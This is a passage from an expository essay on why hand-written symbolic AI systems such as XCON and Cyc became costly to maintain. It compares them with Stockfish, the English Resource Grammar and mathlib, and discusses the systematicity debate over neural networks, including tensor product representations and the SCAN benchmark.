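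A set of n rules contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The 250 rules of the first version formed 31,125 pairs, and 6,200 rules form 19,216,900, so a 25-fold increase in rules produced a more than 600-fold increase in pairs. An engineer who spent one minute on each pair would need about 160 years, at 2,000 working hours a year. The work would be out of date long before then, since changing half the rules affects about three-quarters of the pairs.

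Most pairs of rules are unrelated, and nobody would check them all. McDermott had grouped R1's rules by task for this reason. If 6,200 rules fall into 100 equal groups, only about 189,000 pairs, or 1 per cent of the total, have both members in the same group. But an engineer can ignore the other 99 per cent only if rules in different groups cannot affect each other. Rules that share a working memory can affect each other across groups, as the rule about cabinets affected the rules about slots.

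Wright (1993) calls the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid the most serious drawback of R1 (also called XCON), and cites Digital's estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of the product knowledge changed each year. Much of the rewriting was therefore needed because Digital kept releasing new products, which a configurer of any design would have had to keep up with. R1's design can explain why each change was difficult, but it explains much less about why there were so many.

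Digital responded with a new rule language, RIME, short for "R1's Implicit Made Explicit", and began rewriting XCON in it. Programmers using RIME divided the work into named problem areas and stated each rule's job, such as proposing a step, rejecting a proposal, or carrying out the chosen step. This separated decisions about the order of work from conditions about hardware, much as Clancey had done for medicine in NEOMYCIN. In the example above, rule A would only propose a slot for the multiplexer, and a separate rule could reject any proposal that lacked panel space. The cabinet engineer's change would then leave the multiplexer without a place, and somebody would notice.

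Digital was still writing the new version when Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME's potential to make maintenance easier, and Bachant had worked on the language. Their paper therefore describes what the design should achieve, not a reduction in maintenance costs recorded over several years. Ajit (2008), in *Constraint Capture and Maintenance in Engineering Design*, credits XCON with first bringing maintenance problems to light in engineering. One problem Ajit describes is knowing which parts of a knowledge base to discard when the assumptions behind them are no longer true.

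### Cyc's plan to make knowledge cheaper

Doug Lenat thought that adding knowledge took a lot of work because programs had too little of it to begin with. People usually learn something new by comparing it with something they already know and noting the differences. If a program already has a good entry for lions, an author can copy it and change a few details to make one for tigers. On this view, each addition makes the next one easier, and the difficult part is getting started, which Lenat later compared to priming a pump.

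In 1985, Lenat and colleagues published a plan based on a one-volume encyclopedia. They would first encode about 400 articles, all as different from each other as possible, along with the common sense needed to understand them. Between 1988 and 1993, about 10 to 50 less specialised workers would add the other 30,000 articles by copying and editing. At one paragraph per person per day, this came to about 150 person-years. MCC, a consortium of American technology companies, funded the project. According to Stanford Magazine, MCC grew out of a fear in 1982 that Japanese firms would take over the world computer market.

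The team's first article was three sentences about coke, the fuel used in blast furnaces. To represent what a reader needs to know, they wrote down that half a piece of coke is still a piece of coke, that a fuel is normally used up when it releases its energy, and that people run an industrial process when its products are worth more than what goes in. Even the word "hard" caused trouble. Coke is hard compared with coal but not with steel, so the team had to replace their entry for hardness with one that compared coke with other solid fuels.

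In late 1985, an average article required dozens of new common-sense entries. Lenat and colleagues guessed that after the first few thousand articles, this would fall to about one new entry for every ten articles. The plan depended on this guess, because 30,000 articles would need 720,000 entries at two dozen per article, but 3,000 at the lower rate. The team promised to reconsider the whole project if it could not get through a sample of every type of article within a few years.

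### From frames to logic

Cyc began with frames. A frame is a record about one thing, with slots for its attributes, so the frame for coke had a colour slot with the value "grey". Frames suit simple facts but are awkward for "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", which relates three things, or for a statement about what one country believes another country wants. Around 1990 the team moved to a language based on predicate logic, where "between" can take three arguments, and had to re-enter much of their earlier work. The new language, CycL, also had higher-order features, which allow statements about relations and about other statements. An author could state, for instance, that "taller than" is transitive.

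The Cyc team also abandoned numerical certainties like MYCIN's 0.8. Developers of expert systems had been adjusting the fourth and fifth decimal places to make one rule slightly outweigh another, and dozens of people could not do this consistently across hundreds of thousands of rules. In Cyc, most statements were simply true by default. The system could also record that one statement was less likely than another, and it weighed arguments for and against a conclusion.

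Inference in such an expressive language was slow, so Cyc's developers wrote special-purpose inference engines for common kinds of question. For example, a classification engine can find out whether a surgeon is a person by following stored links from surgeons to doctors and from doctors to people, without considering Cyc's other rules. Cyc had about 20 engines around 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. It kept its knowledge in one form for people to read and translated it into other forms for the engines.

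Lenat and colleagues accepted that, as a result, Cyc would no longer be guaranteed to find every conclusion that followed from its knowledge. An author might enter a correct fact and still get no answer to a question that depended on it, because no engine connected the two. Extending Cyc could then mean writing a new engine as well as new facts.

Consistency was a separate difficulty, because many statements are true only in some settings. People can see each other's noses, but not in total darkness, and vampires exist in some novels. Cyc dealt with this by assigning each statement to one or more contexts, so that it could hold statements that would otherwise contradict each other. This kept conflicts local, much as grouping did for XCON's rules, but authors had to decide where each statement belonged. By 2010 there were more than 20,000 contexts, in a hierarchy up to 50 levels deep, and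 even a trained person could take several minutes to choose the right one. Choosing took more effort as Cyc grew, when according to the pump-priming argument it should have taken less.

### Forty years of predictions

Lenat often gave dates for Cyc's progress, and it repeatedly missed them.

| Year | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Staff will encode some 30,000 encyclopedia articles between 1988 and 1993. | By about 1990 the team had turned from the articles to the knowledge that articles leave out. |
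| 1991 | Cyc will have about 10 million facts by 1994 or 1995, and will then learn more easily by reading than from its staff. | It had about 1 million hand-written statements in 1995. |
| 1995 | Cyc is close to the point where it can support learning from text, and hopes for the next ten years are very high. | In 2001 Lenat was still looking for a way to speed up entry, and turned to volunteers on the internet. |
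| 2001 | With the volunteers' help, Cyc will have 100 million statements by 2007. | It had about 30 million in 2022. |

By 2022 Cyc had used about 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars. These totals are outside estimates based on talks, papers and press reports, because Cycorp, the company that took Cyc over from MCC, did not publish full accounts. They agree with the figures Lenat and colleagues gave for 1995, when a person-century of work had produced about a million statements using 100,000 concepts.

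In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would take at least 1,000 person-years of labour and probably twice that, which is about what it took. But the effort did not produce what he had expected, a system that could go on to teach itself.

### What one assertion cost

Cyc's developers estimated that writing a rule took about 80 minutes, including working out what it should be, testing it and debugging it. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the size of the knowledge base. The table assumes 2,000 working hours a year.

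| Basis | Assertions | Person-years | Average time per assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers' estimate for a rule | 1 million | 667 | 80 minutes |
| Cyc in 1995 | 1 million | 100 | 12 minutes |
| Cyc in 2022 | 30 million | 2,000 | 8 minutes |

A hundred person-years is enough time to write 150,000 rules at 80 minutes each, with no other work. So if the estimate is right, at least 85 per cent of the first million assertions must have been much easier to write than a typical rule. Some may have been converted from the older frames, and many were probably short statements of classification.

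Lenat and colleagues gave an example from Cyc, which had about a thousand occupations and a thousand statements such as "Surgeons are doctors" to classify them. It also had a general rule that two occupations are likely to be separate unless one is a kind of the other. This rule made about a million statements like "Surgeons are rarely masons" unnecessary, but it counts as one assertion, just as "Surgeons are doctors" does. If the team had left the rule out and generated the million statements by machine, Cyc would have looked twice as large without being any more capable. Lenat called the exact number of assertions a red herring, and for the same reason Cyc's 30 million assertions cannot be compared directly with XCON's 6,200 rules.

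A better test of the 1985 plan is whether additions became cheaper as Cyc grew. The cost of each new assertion seems to have fallen about sevenfold after 2015. But by then the company was working mainly for commercial customers, and encoding business rules that a customer has already written down is easier than working out what everyone knows about fuel. The cost may have fallen because the subject changed, rather than because the knowledge already in Cyc made additions easier.

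### What Cyc was good for

Cyc's defenders can point out that customers kept paying for it. Cycorp became a separate company at the end of 1994 and supported itself through contracts with government agencies and businesses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project at the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors looking for patients for clinical studies could type requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (an operation to drain fluid from around the heart). Cycorp's publication list includes a 2010 paper on answering such questions from clinical researchers. Users could also trace an answer back to the statements used to derive it, which is the advantage that Lenat and Marcus stress.

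An early prototype illustrates what common sense could add to such work. It searched personnel records for entries that could not be true, such as an employee hired before she was born or one who was his own emergency contact. A programmer can write a separate check for each of these errors, but must think of the error first. General knowledge about births, jobs and emergencies might also expose errors that nobody had thought of.

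Critics reply that Cyc's known commercial uses look much like the database and expert-system work that other companies do without a vast store of common sense. Cyc has no record on public AI benchmarks, and outsiders have had little chance to test it. Cycorp released part of the knowledge base as OpenCyc in 2001 but withdrew it in 2017, and closed a fuller version for researchers around 2019. The 1985 plan proposed connecting Cyc to other programs and measuring how much they improved. That would be a good way to settle the matter, but nobody outside the company can do it without access to the system. The contracts are evidence that Cycorp sold something useful, but they don't show how much of its value came from the common sense.

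In 2016 Lenat gave "the doneness of Cyc" as one reason for a new commercial push. According to MIT Technology Review, he thought most of the knowledge still to be added belonged to particular fields such as finance or oncology. But the Cleveland Clinic project had needed new medical knowledge and a new interface before doctors could use it. Lenat died in August 2023. Cycorp was still in business in 2025 and had supported itself entirely through commercial work since 2016. There was no sign, however, that Cyc had begun to extend its own knowledge by reading, as Lenat had expected it to do in the mid-1990s.

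## Is the fault in the symbols or in writing them by hand?

XCON and Cyc were both symbolic and hand-written, so their troubles do not show which property was responsible. If symbols and rules are the wrong material for intelligence, having a machine write them will not help much. If the trouble came from writing them by hand, machine-written programs might keep the advantages of explicit structure with much less work. People have defended both diagnoses for decades, but the few systems that changed one property and kept the other are better evidence than the arguments alone.

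### Skill without stated rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus blamed the symbols. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he attacked the assumption that people act intelligently by following rules, even unconsciously. A physicist can use equations to describe how a cyclist stays upright, but the cyclist need not solve them. Dreyfus also argued that rules lead to a regress, because to apply a rule, someone has to recognise that it covers the situation. If a second rule governs that recognition, a third must govern the use of the second, and so on. He concluded that applying rules depends on a practical grasp of what matters, which people get from having bodies, needs and years of practice.

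The regress stops early in a computer. MYCIN's engine compared the symbol for "gram-negative" with the symbol in the patient's record, and the circuits needed no further rule to do it. The argument is stronger when applied to the step before, in which a physician had to describe the patient in MYCIN's terms. The cholera case showed how much those terms could leave out.

In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that beginners use stated rules and experts mostly recognise what to do. They had the chess master Julio Kaplan play at five seconds a move while adding numbers read to him about once a second, and he still held his own against a slightly weaker master. One player is weak evidence, though the claim fits Clancey's experience with physicians who could not justify rules they followed. The claim is also about people, and a machine can play expertly in a different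 way. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining around 200 million positions a second.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, objected to symbols on engineering grounds. In the 1980s he built robots from layers of simple behaviour. One layer kept the robot away from obstacles, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Each reacted to the sensors directly, without using a central model of the room. Brooks rejected explicit goals and the requirement that a robot track every object and match each with a symbol, but he did not reject all representation. The historical survey *Intelligence without Representation*, which shares its title with his best-known paper, quotes his later clarification that a robot may hold partial models of the world.

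He and his students also designed every layer of his robots by hand, so the robots show what happens when designers drop the central symbols but keep the handwork. The robots coped well with cluttered rooms, but Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, reports that most programmers could not follow the interplay between dozens of such components. XCON's engineers had much the same difficulty with rules.

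### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, blames built-in human knowledge. He argues that researchers plan as if computing power were fixed, which makes adding their own knowledge look like the best way to improve a program. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, it grows less than threefold during a three-year project but about a thousandfold over twenty years. Methods that can use the extra power then overtake the hand-built ones. Built-in knowledge can even get in the way by complicating the program.

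Sutton says that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, methods built on human understanding of the subject lost to large-scale search or learning. Chess supports his argument less well than he suggests, since Deep Blue's designers also gave it a hand-built evaluation with about 8,000 features. Speech recognition is a better example. In a 1970s competition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and later systems relied on such knowledge even less.

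Sutton's essay credits the 1997 chess victory to search and says that learning played no big role in it. A chess search lists legal moves, applies one, and gets a new position, which is symbol manipulation. The essay's argument therefore doesn't count against symbols unless people supply the content. Readers often take it as an argument for neural networks and against symbols, though. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) describes it this way, and says that early chess programs with human strategies lost to programs fed game data. Sutton himself has since conflated using symbols with writing them by hand. The same article quotes him as saying that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake."

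A week after the essay appeared, Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that learning moves human ingenuity elsewhere without removing it. His main example was the convolutional network, which for years was the standard design for labelling images. Its designers built in the fact that an object is the same object wherever it appears in the picture, and Brooks thought it pedantic to make a network learn this from data. A layer that turns a grid of 100 by 100 pixels into another grid of the same size needs 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million weights if every output has its own weight for every input. A convolution over three-by-three patches reuses the same nine weights everywhere. Brooks added that people also choose the architecture, collect the training images and write the labels, and that any comparison should count this work and the electricity.

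Later results supported Sutton on whether convolution has to be built in, and Brooks on how much it takes to do without it. In 2020 researchers at Google showed that a vision transformer, a network without convolution's built-in assumption, could match the best convolutional networks after training on about 300 million images. Trained on only the 1.3 million images of a standard collection, it did somewhat worse, so the built-in knowledge was a substitute for data. That knowledge was also much more general than an XCON rule. The nine-weight design works for photographs in general, while the rule about multiplexers applied to one kind of component until Digital replaced it.

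As a commenter on Brooks's post pointed out, the hard part is encoding knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones.

### Joining symbols to learning

Gary Marcus thinks that both symbols and learning are necessary. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he complains that most neural networks take in and produce simple lists or grids of numbers, with nothing like a database record for an individual. In a database, a clerk can change a person's address without changing anything else about them, and the same operation works for a customer who joined a minute ago. Marcus distinguishes networks that carry out symbol manipulation from those that do without it, and allows for hybrids of the two. He attributes the popularity of networks without symbol manipulation to sociology rather than logic.

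Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, argue again that scaling alone is not enough for AI. They call neuro-symbolic methods the most promising route to systems that combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning, but admit that the field is a "broad church". That breadth makes their position hard to refute, because both a network trained on logical formulas and a program that calls a calculator can count as evidence for it.

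According to Scientific American, Jiayuan Mao built a hybrid in which a neural network recognises objects, such as a red rubber ball, and a symbolic program answers questions about how they are arranged. She says that a network alone would need 700,000 examples to reach 99 per cent accuracy, while the hybrid needs 70,000 and still reaches 92 per cent with 7,000. But the task, like SHRDLU's blocks world, has a small set of shapes, colours and relations. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has called neuro-symbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way networks learn.

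Researchers are trying more hybrids. *Symbols and Neurons*, by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, reviewed 273 studies that used symbolic structure to explain or constrain deep networks. It classed 123 of them as hybrids, with a marked rise after 2020. It also found that evaluation methods varied widely and that few studies tested the results on people.

### What AAAI's survey asked

Advocates of hybrids often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scholarly society. AAAI (2025) received 475 responses, two-thirds of them from academics. Slightly more than 55 per cent of the respondents, or about 260 people, chose to answer the questions on reasoning. One question asked for the minimum percentage of symbolic AI techniques required to reach human-level reasoning. The answers were:

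| Minimum share of symbolic techniques | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 25 per cent or less | 38.2% |
| At least 50 per cent | 61.8% |
| At least 75 per cent (included in the row above) | 24.8% |

So about 160 people put the share at half or more. It is unclear what they took "share" to mean, since half of a program's lines of code can be symbolic while almost all of its computation is neural. The question also left open whether people or machines would write the symbolic part.

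Other questions in the survey are easy to confuse with this one. Scientific American reports that "the vast majority" of members said neural networks alone would not be enough to match or surpass human intelligence. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76 per cent thought scaling up existing systems was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Someone who doubts that scaling will work could still expect a new kind of neural network to succeed without symbols.

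Most respondents did not equate reasoning with formal logic. Only 37.4 per cent said a process must guarantee correct results to count as reasoning, and 23.7 per cent said it needs a formal system and solver. But 76.9 per cent rated integrating learning and reasoning as very important. They gave these opinions around the winter of 2024–25, and the models have improved a great deal since. Their answers show that Marcus's view was common in the society but don't establish that it is right.

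### Stockfish keeps its search and replaces its judgement

Stockfish, a free chess program developed by volunteers, comes close to an experiment on this question. To choose a move, it searches through legal moves, the opponent's replies, and so on to some depth. An evaluation function scores each position where the search stops, and the search passes these scores back up, assuming that each side picks its best move.

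Suppose move A allows two replies, leading to positions that Stockfish scores +0.3 and −2.0, and move B allows two, leading to +0.1 and +0.2. The opponent would answer A with the −2.0 reply and B with the +0.1 reply, so Stockfish plays B. If it had searched B first, it could have rejected A as soon as it reached the −2.0 reply, without examining the other one. Skipping replies this way lets it search much deeper.

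Until 2020, people wrote both stages. The evaluation added up points for material, king safety, pawn structure and many other features that chess players would recognise. In August 2020 the developers kept the search but added a small neural network to score positions instead, of a kind Yu Nasu had invented for Japanese chess. Stockfish 12, released that September, was the first version with the network. The project announced that in matches against Stockfish 11 it typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost.

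The developers' tests put the gain at very roughly 100 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings. On that scale, a player with a lead of D points should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

with a draw counting as half a win. For D = 100 this is 0.64. Stockfish was already far stronger than any person, and the network took longer to score each position, so the search examined fewer of them. The better judgement more than made up for it.

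The first networks learned from millions of positions that Stockfish had scored by searching with its hand-written evaluation, so their training drew on human chess knowledge. For a while Stockfish kept the old evaluation for lopsided positions, but the developers deleted it in 2023, and Stockfish 16.1 was released without it in February 2024.

This result supports Sutton's view of hand-written judgement, but it is evidence against blaming symbols themselves. The rules of chess pass the commenter's test because they exclude every illegal move and no legal one, while the rule that a knight is worth about three pawns fails it in some positions. Dreyfus could fairly say that the network judges a position at a glance, which he thought rules could not do, but it does so inside an explicit search.

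Other researchers removed the search instead. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network with 270 million parameters on positions that Stockfish had scored using search. The network picked moves without looking ahead and reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans online, which is grandmaster level. It was still weaker than Stockfish.

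People also still write the search, including dozens of rules of thumb about which moves to skip and which to examine more deeply. These rules interact at least as much as XCON's did. But since 2013, a system called Fishtest has tested each proposed change by playing thousands of games on volunteers' computers between versions with and without it. A developer does not have to work out how a new rule will affect the others, because the games measure the total effect. Developers also use the tests to find rules they can delete.

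### A grammar of English with learned preferences

The English Resource Grammar reverses the arrangement. Its content is written by hand, and a learned model chooses among the analyses it produces. Dan Flickinger, a linguist at Stanford, has been its main author since 1993. The grammar contains detailed syntax rules and a dictionary of tens of thousands of entries. Each rule has a matching operation on meanings, as in the arithmetic language, so a program that applies the grammar to a sentence gets an explicit account of who did what to whom.

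Usually it gets many. In "I saw the man in the park with a telescope", the park may be where the man was or where the seeing happened, and the telescope may belong to the seeing, the man or the park. Not every combination is possible, which leaves five structures. With five such phrases in a row there are 132. People cannot write rules to choose among them, because the choice depends on what usually happens with telescopes. The grammar's developers instead had annotators pick the right analysis for thousands of sentences and trained a statistical model on their choices. It gives each analysis t a score w(t), the sum of learned weights for the features it contains, and turns the scores into probabilities:

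P(t) = exp(w(t)) / Σ exp(w(t′)),

where the sum runs over all the analyses t′ of the sentence. If a sentence has two analyses with scores of 2 and 1, the first gets a probability of 0.73. The learned part only ranks. Every meaning it can choose comes from the grammar.

In *Layers of Interpretation* (2015), Bender, Flickinger and colleagues put the grammar's coverage at about 85 to 95 per cent of sentences in sources such as newspapers and Wikipedia. That is impressive for a hand-written system in an open domain. But a sentence counts as covered if the grammar gives it at least one analysis, even if that analysis is wrong. If each sentence has a one-in-ten chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of covering every sentence in a 20-sentence article is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent.

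In *Accurate SHRG-Based Semantic Parsing* (2018), Chen, Sun and Wan reported a trained neural parser about as accurate as those that use the grammar directly. In *Towards Collaborative Neural-Symbolic Graph Semantic Parsing via Uncertainty* (2022), Lin, Liu and Shang's network beat the grammar-based parser on ordinary test sentences but became much less accurate on rare constructions, which the grammar-based parser handled better. They got the best result by letting the grammar-based parser influence the network when the network's uncertainty was high.

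This looks like good evidence for Marcus, with two complications. The trained parsers learned from analyses that the grammar had produced, so their success depends partly on Flickinger's decades of work. But most people who want a translation or a summary don't need an analysis of each sentence, and language models can translate and summarize without one. Sutton's lesson held for the market in language software, even though the grammar kept improving.

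### Two million lines that keep working

Lean's mathematical library, mathlib, is the strongest evidence against the view that hand-written symbolic systems must become unmanageable as they grow. XCON had become hard to change at 6,200 rules, whereas mathlib, begun in 2017, had about a million lines by 2023, when its contributors finished moving it to a new version of Lean. By 2025 it was approaching two million lines, with more than 200,000 theorems and over 500 contributors. People wrote nearly all of this, although AI systems have begun to write proofs as well.

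The proof kernel checks every addition to mathlib. Checking each one separately is enough because theorems do not interfere with each other as XCON's rules did. Mathematical proof is monotonic, so a new theorem cannot make an old one false. Someone who adds a theorem about prime numbers does not need to know what the library contains about geometry.

Changing a definition is riskier, because thousands of theorems may depend on it. If a contributor changes the definition of "prime" so that 1 counts as a prime, then 6 has two prime factorisations, 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3, and the theorem that every number has a unique factorisation into primes is false. Its proof fails the next time the computer checks the library. Unlike XCON's engineers, the contributor then gets a list of the files that no longer work.

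One part of mathlib does behave like XCON. Lean's simplifier automatically tries a long list of known equations, and adding a new one can change the steps it takes in an old proof and make that proof fail. The theorem is still true, but someone has to repair its proof. Again, though, the failure shows up at the next check, before it reaches users.

Growing the library still takes a lot of human work. *Growing Mathlib* (2025) describes tools for coping with changes that break existing work, slow checking times and more contributions than the reviewers can handle. People also have to read each new definition, since the kernel cannot check whether it captures the intended idea. These readers have an advantage over McCarthy's physicians, however, because a mathematical object has only the properties that follow from its definition, while a patient can die of something a formal description leaves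 out.

### What XCON and Cyc lacked

The systems that grew had some combination of a limited vocabulary, an automatic check on changes, and a subject that changes slowly.

| System | Vocabulary | Check on a change | Change in the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's search | Pieces, squares and moves | Thousands of automatic games | None |
| English Resource Grammar | Open list of words, fairly stable constructions | Automatic reruns on stored sentences; people judge the differences | Slow |
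| mathlib | Terms defined in the library | Machine check of every proof | Old theorems stay true |
| XCON | Components on sale, with new ones arriving constantly | Experts and reports from the factory | About half the rules each year |
| Cyc | Anything people commonly know | No automatic test of whether a statement is true | Mostly slow |

Automatic checking seems to matter most. English has an open vocabulary, yet its hand-written grammar kept growing for three decades, helped in part by stored examples that show which analyses a change has affected. Hand-written systems can also survive fast change. Tax software needs new rules every year, but legislators publish those rules and an accountant can work out the right answer for a test case, whereas XCON's engineers often learned the right answer from a complaint. Five systems chosen for their differences are not enough to determine how much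 each condition contributes, and two of them, Stockfish and mathlib, meet all three.

These cases weaken the claim that symbols themselves were at fault wherever people can state the problem completely, as in chess and mathematics. The claim is more plausible for Cyc. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, told Scientific American that turning common sense into mathematics "is almost surely a bad idea" because common-sense rules, such as the rule that people love their children, have so many exceptions. A learning algorithm that wrote Cyc's rules would have faced the same exceptions and needed some way to discover which of its rules were wrong.

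Writing the systems by hand explains the expense of both projects better than it explains their errors. Even if a machine had written all of XCON's rules in an afternoon, Digital would still have needed a test for panel space to discover a shortage before someone tried to build the computer.

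## Do neural networks compose without being given symbols?

In Stockfish and the English Resource Grammar, people wrote the structure by hand and used training for the judgement. If a network could learn compositional structure from examples alone, people would have less reason to write it by hand. The classic argument against this possibility is *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. "Connectionism" is an older name for the use of neural networks as models of the mind.

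### The argument from systematicity

Nobody who speaks English understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". A traveller who has memorised a phrase book might, because each phrase is a separate thing to learn. Fodor and Pylyshyn call the property that speakers have and the traveller lacks systematicity. They think that thought has it too, even in animals. They were prepared to bet that few animals could learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle but be unable to learn the reverse, though they allowed for exceptions such as the shape of a predator, which an animal may recognise as a whole. Their argument runs roughly like this:

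1. Thought is systematic. Whoever can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The only known explanation is that the two thoughts are made of the same parts, and that mental processes respond to how those parts are arranged.
3. The states of a network have no such parts. They are connected only by cause and effect, so a network could have one of the two thoughts without the other.
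4. A designer can build a network whose states do have parts, but that network is then a way of running a symbol system, as a computer chip is.
5. Networks therefore either fail to explain systematicity or explain it by implementing a symbol system.

McLaughlin (2009) concludes in *Systematicity redux* that connectionist theory is either inadequate or not an alternative to symbols. The second outcome is less of a problem for an engineer than for a psychologist, because if training produced a working symbol system inside a network, nobody would have to write it by hand, although it might be very hard to read.

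Fodor and Pylyshyn expected the reply that a network can be systematic if it happens to have the right units, and answered that this is not enough. The theory of networks allows a network that infers "John went to the store" from a list of two or four people who went, but not from a list of three. They wanted a mechanism that guarantees that any network able to make one of these inferences can also make the others.

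### Symbol systems can have gaps too

This demand is hard on symbol systems as well. Compare two small grammars:

- A sentence is a noun phrase, then "loves", then a noun phrase. "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases.
- A sentence is a subject, then "loves", then an object. "John" is a subject, and "the girl" is an object.

The first grammar produces four sentences, including "the girl loves John". The second produces only "John loves the girl". Both are explicit and can have a compositional semantics, so explicit structure allows systematicity but does not ensure it. Whoever writes the grammar also has to choose categories that let the parts swap positions, and a defender of symbols has to explain why minds use such categories.

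Fodor and Pylyshyn answer that a theory with structured representations would need special provisions to produce such gaps. The second grammar does need an extra category, but English pronouns work much like it, since "he" can be a subject and "him" an object but not the other way round. The argument shows that simple grammars tend to be systematic and that a network's design alone creates no such tendency. Experiments are needed to find out whether training creates one.

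### Storing "John loves Mary" in four numbers

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky directly disputed the third premise. In 1990 he described the tensor product representation, a way for a network's activity to have parts. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists it among several models proposed as answers to the challenge. The representation stores a structure by attaching each filler, such as John, to a role, such as the person who loves. The example below leaves out the verb and uses two roles that belong to "loves".

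1. Give each person a vector, which is a list of numbers. Let John be (1, 2) and Mary (3, 1).
2. Give each role a vector too. Let "lover" be (0.6, 0.8) and "loved" be (0.8, −0.6). Both have length 1, and they are orthogonal, or at right angles, because 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0.
3. Form the tensor product of each filler with its role by multiplying every number in one by every number in the other. Writing the rows of each grid one after the other, John ⊗ lover is [0.6, 0.8; 1.2, 1.6] and Mary ⊗ loved is [2.4, −1.8; 0.8, −0.6].
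4. Add the two grids. The sentence is S = [3, −1; 2, 1].

To find out who does the loving, multiply S by the "lover" vector, one row at a time. The top row gives 3 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = 1, and the bottom row gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The answer is (1, 2), which is John. Multiplying by the "loved" vector gives (3, 1), which is Mary. In general, if fᵢ is the filler of role rᵢ, then

S r = Σ fᵢ (rᵢ · r),

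where rᵢ · r is 1 if the two role vectors are the same and 0 if they are orthogonal. Every filler drops out except the right one.

"Mary loves John" uses the same four vectors with the fillers swapped, which gives [2.6, 1.8; 2.2, −0.4]. Without the roles, both sentences would reduce to John + Mary = (4, 3). None of the four numbers in S represents John alone, so the representation is as distributed as those in trained networks, yet any person can fill either role.

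Recovery is less accurate if the role vectors overlap. Suppose "loved" is (1, 0) instead. Its product with "lover" is then 0.6 rather than 0, and the sentence becomes [3.6, 0.8; 2.2, 1.6]. Multiplying this by "lover" gives (2.8, 2.6), which is John plus 0.6 times Mary. This is nearer to Mary's vector than to John's, so a program that picked the nearest person would wrongly identify Mary as the lover.

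A designer who knows both role vectors can still recover John exactly by multiplying by (0, 1.25), which is orthogonal to the new "loved" vector and has a dot product of 1 with "lover". But a plane has only two independent directions, so adding a third role for the time would make some interference unavoidable.

Nesting also increases how many numbers are needed. In "Bill thinks that John loves Mary", the whole grid becomes the filler of a role, which doubles its size from four numbers to eight. With 100 numbers for each filler and 10 for each role, five levels of nesting would need ten million numbers.

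Fodor and McLaughlin replied in 1990 that John is not present in S in the way that the word "John" is present in a sentence, and so cannot cause anything. This seems too strong, since a later layer that multiplies S by the "lover" vector will respond differently depending on whether the lover is John or Mary. They also objected that nothing about networks makes them use such a scheme. Smolensky had chosen the vectors, so his mathematics did not show whether a network would learn anything similar from examples.

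### Learning to jump

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested this with a set of artificial commands called SCAN. A small grammar generates 20,910 commands from 13 words, and a matching set of clauses turns each command into a sequence of actions. For example:

- "jump" means JUMP.
- "x twice" means the actions for x, performed two times.
- "x after y" means the actions for y, followed by the actions for x.

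The command "jump after walk twice" means WALK WALK JUMP. A short program with one clause for each construction would get every command right. Lake and Baroni gave their networks only commands and the correct actions. They trained 180 versions of a recurrent network, five times each. Recurrent networks read a sentence one word at a time and were then standard in machine translation.

| Commands in training | Commands in the test | Best average accuracy |
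|---|---|---|
| A random 80 per cent | The other 20 per cent | 99.8% |
| The 16,990 that need up to 22 actions | The 3,920 that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Jump" alone, and every command without "jump" | Every longer command with "jump" | 1.2% |

The first result took more than simple memorisation, since one network trained on only 4 per cent of the commands got about 93 per cent of the others right. But nearly all the shorter pieces of the test commands had appeared in training, so the network mostly had to join familiar pieces.

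Some of the errors on the longer sequences came from ending the output at the wrong point. When Lake and Baroni gave the best network the number of actions to produce, its accuracy rose to 60.2 per cent. Accuracy still fell with length, from about 96 per cent for 24 actions to 23 per cent for 48.

The "jump" result closely matches the gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn described. The networks could carry out "jump" and "walk twice" but almost never "jump twice". A person who learns the invented verb "to dax" understands "dax twice" at once.

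The failure depended on the type of network and on details of the test. Recurrent networks did well when the held-out command was "turn left", whose action also occurs in commands such as "walk left". *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs* (2019) reports that convolutional networks got about 69 per cent of the "jump" commands right. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization, and proposes reversing the task, so that a network must infer the command from the actions. Networks that did well on SCAN did not always do well on the reversed task.

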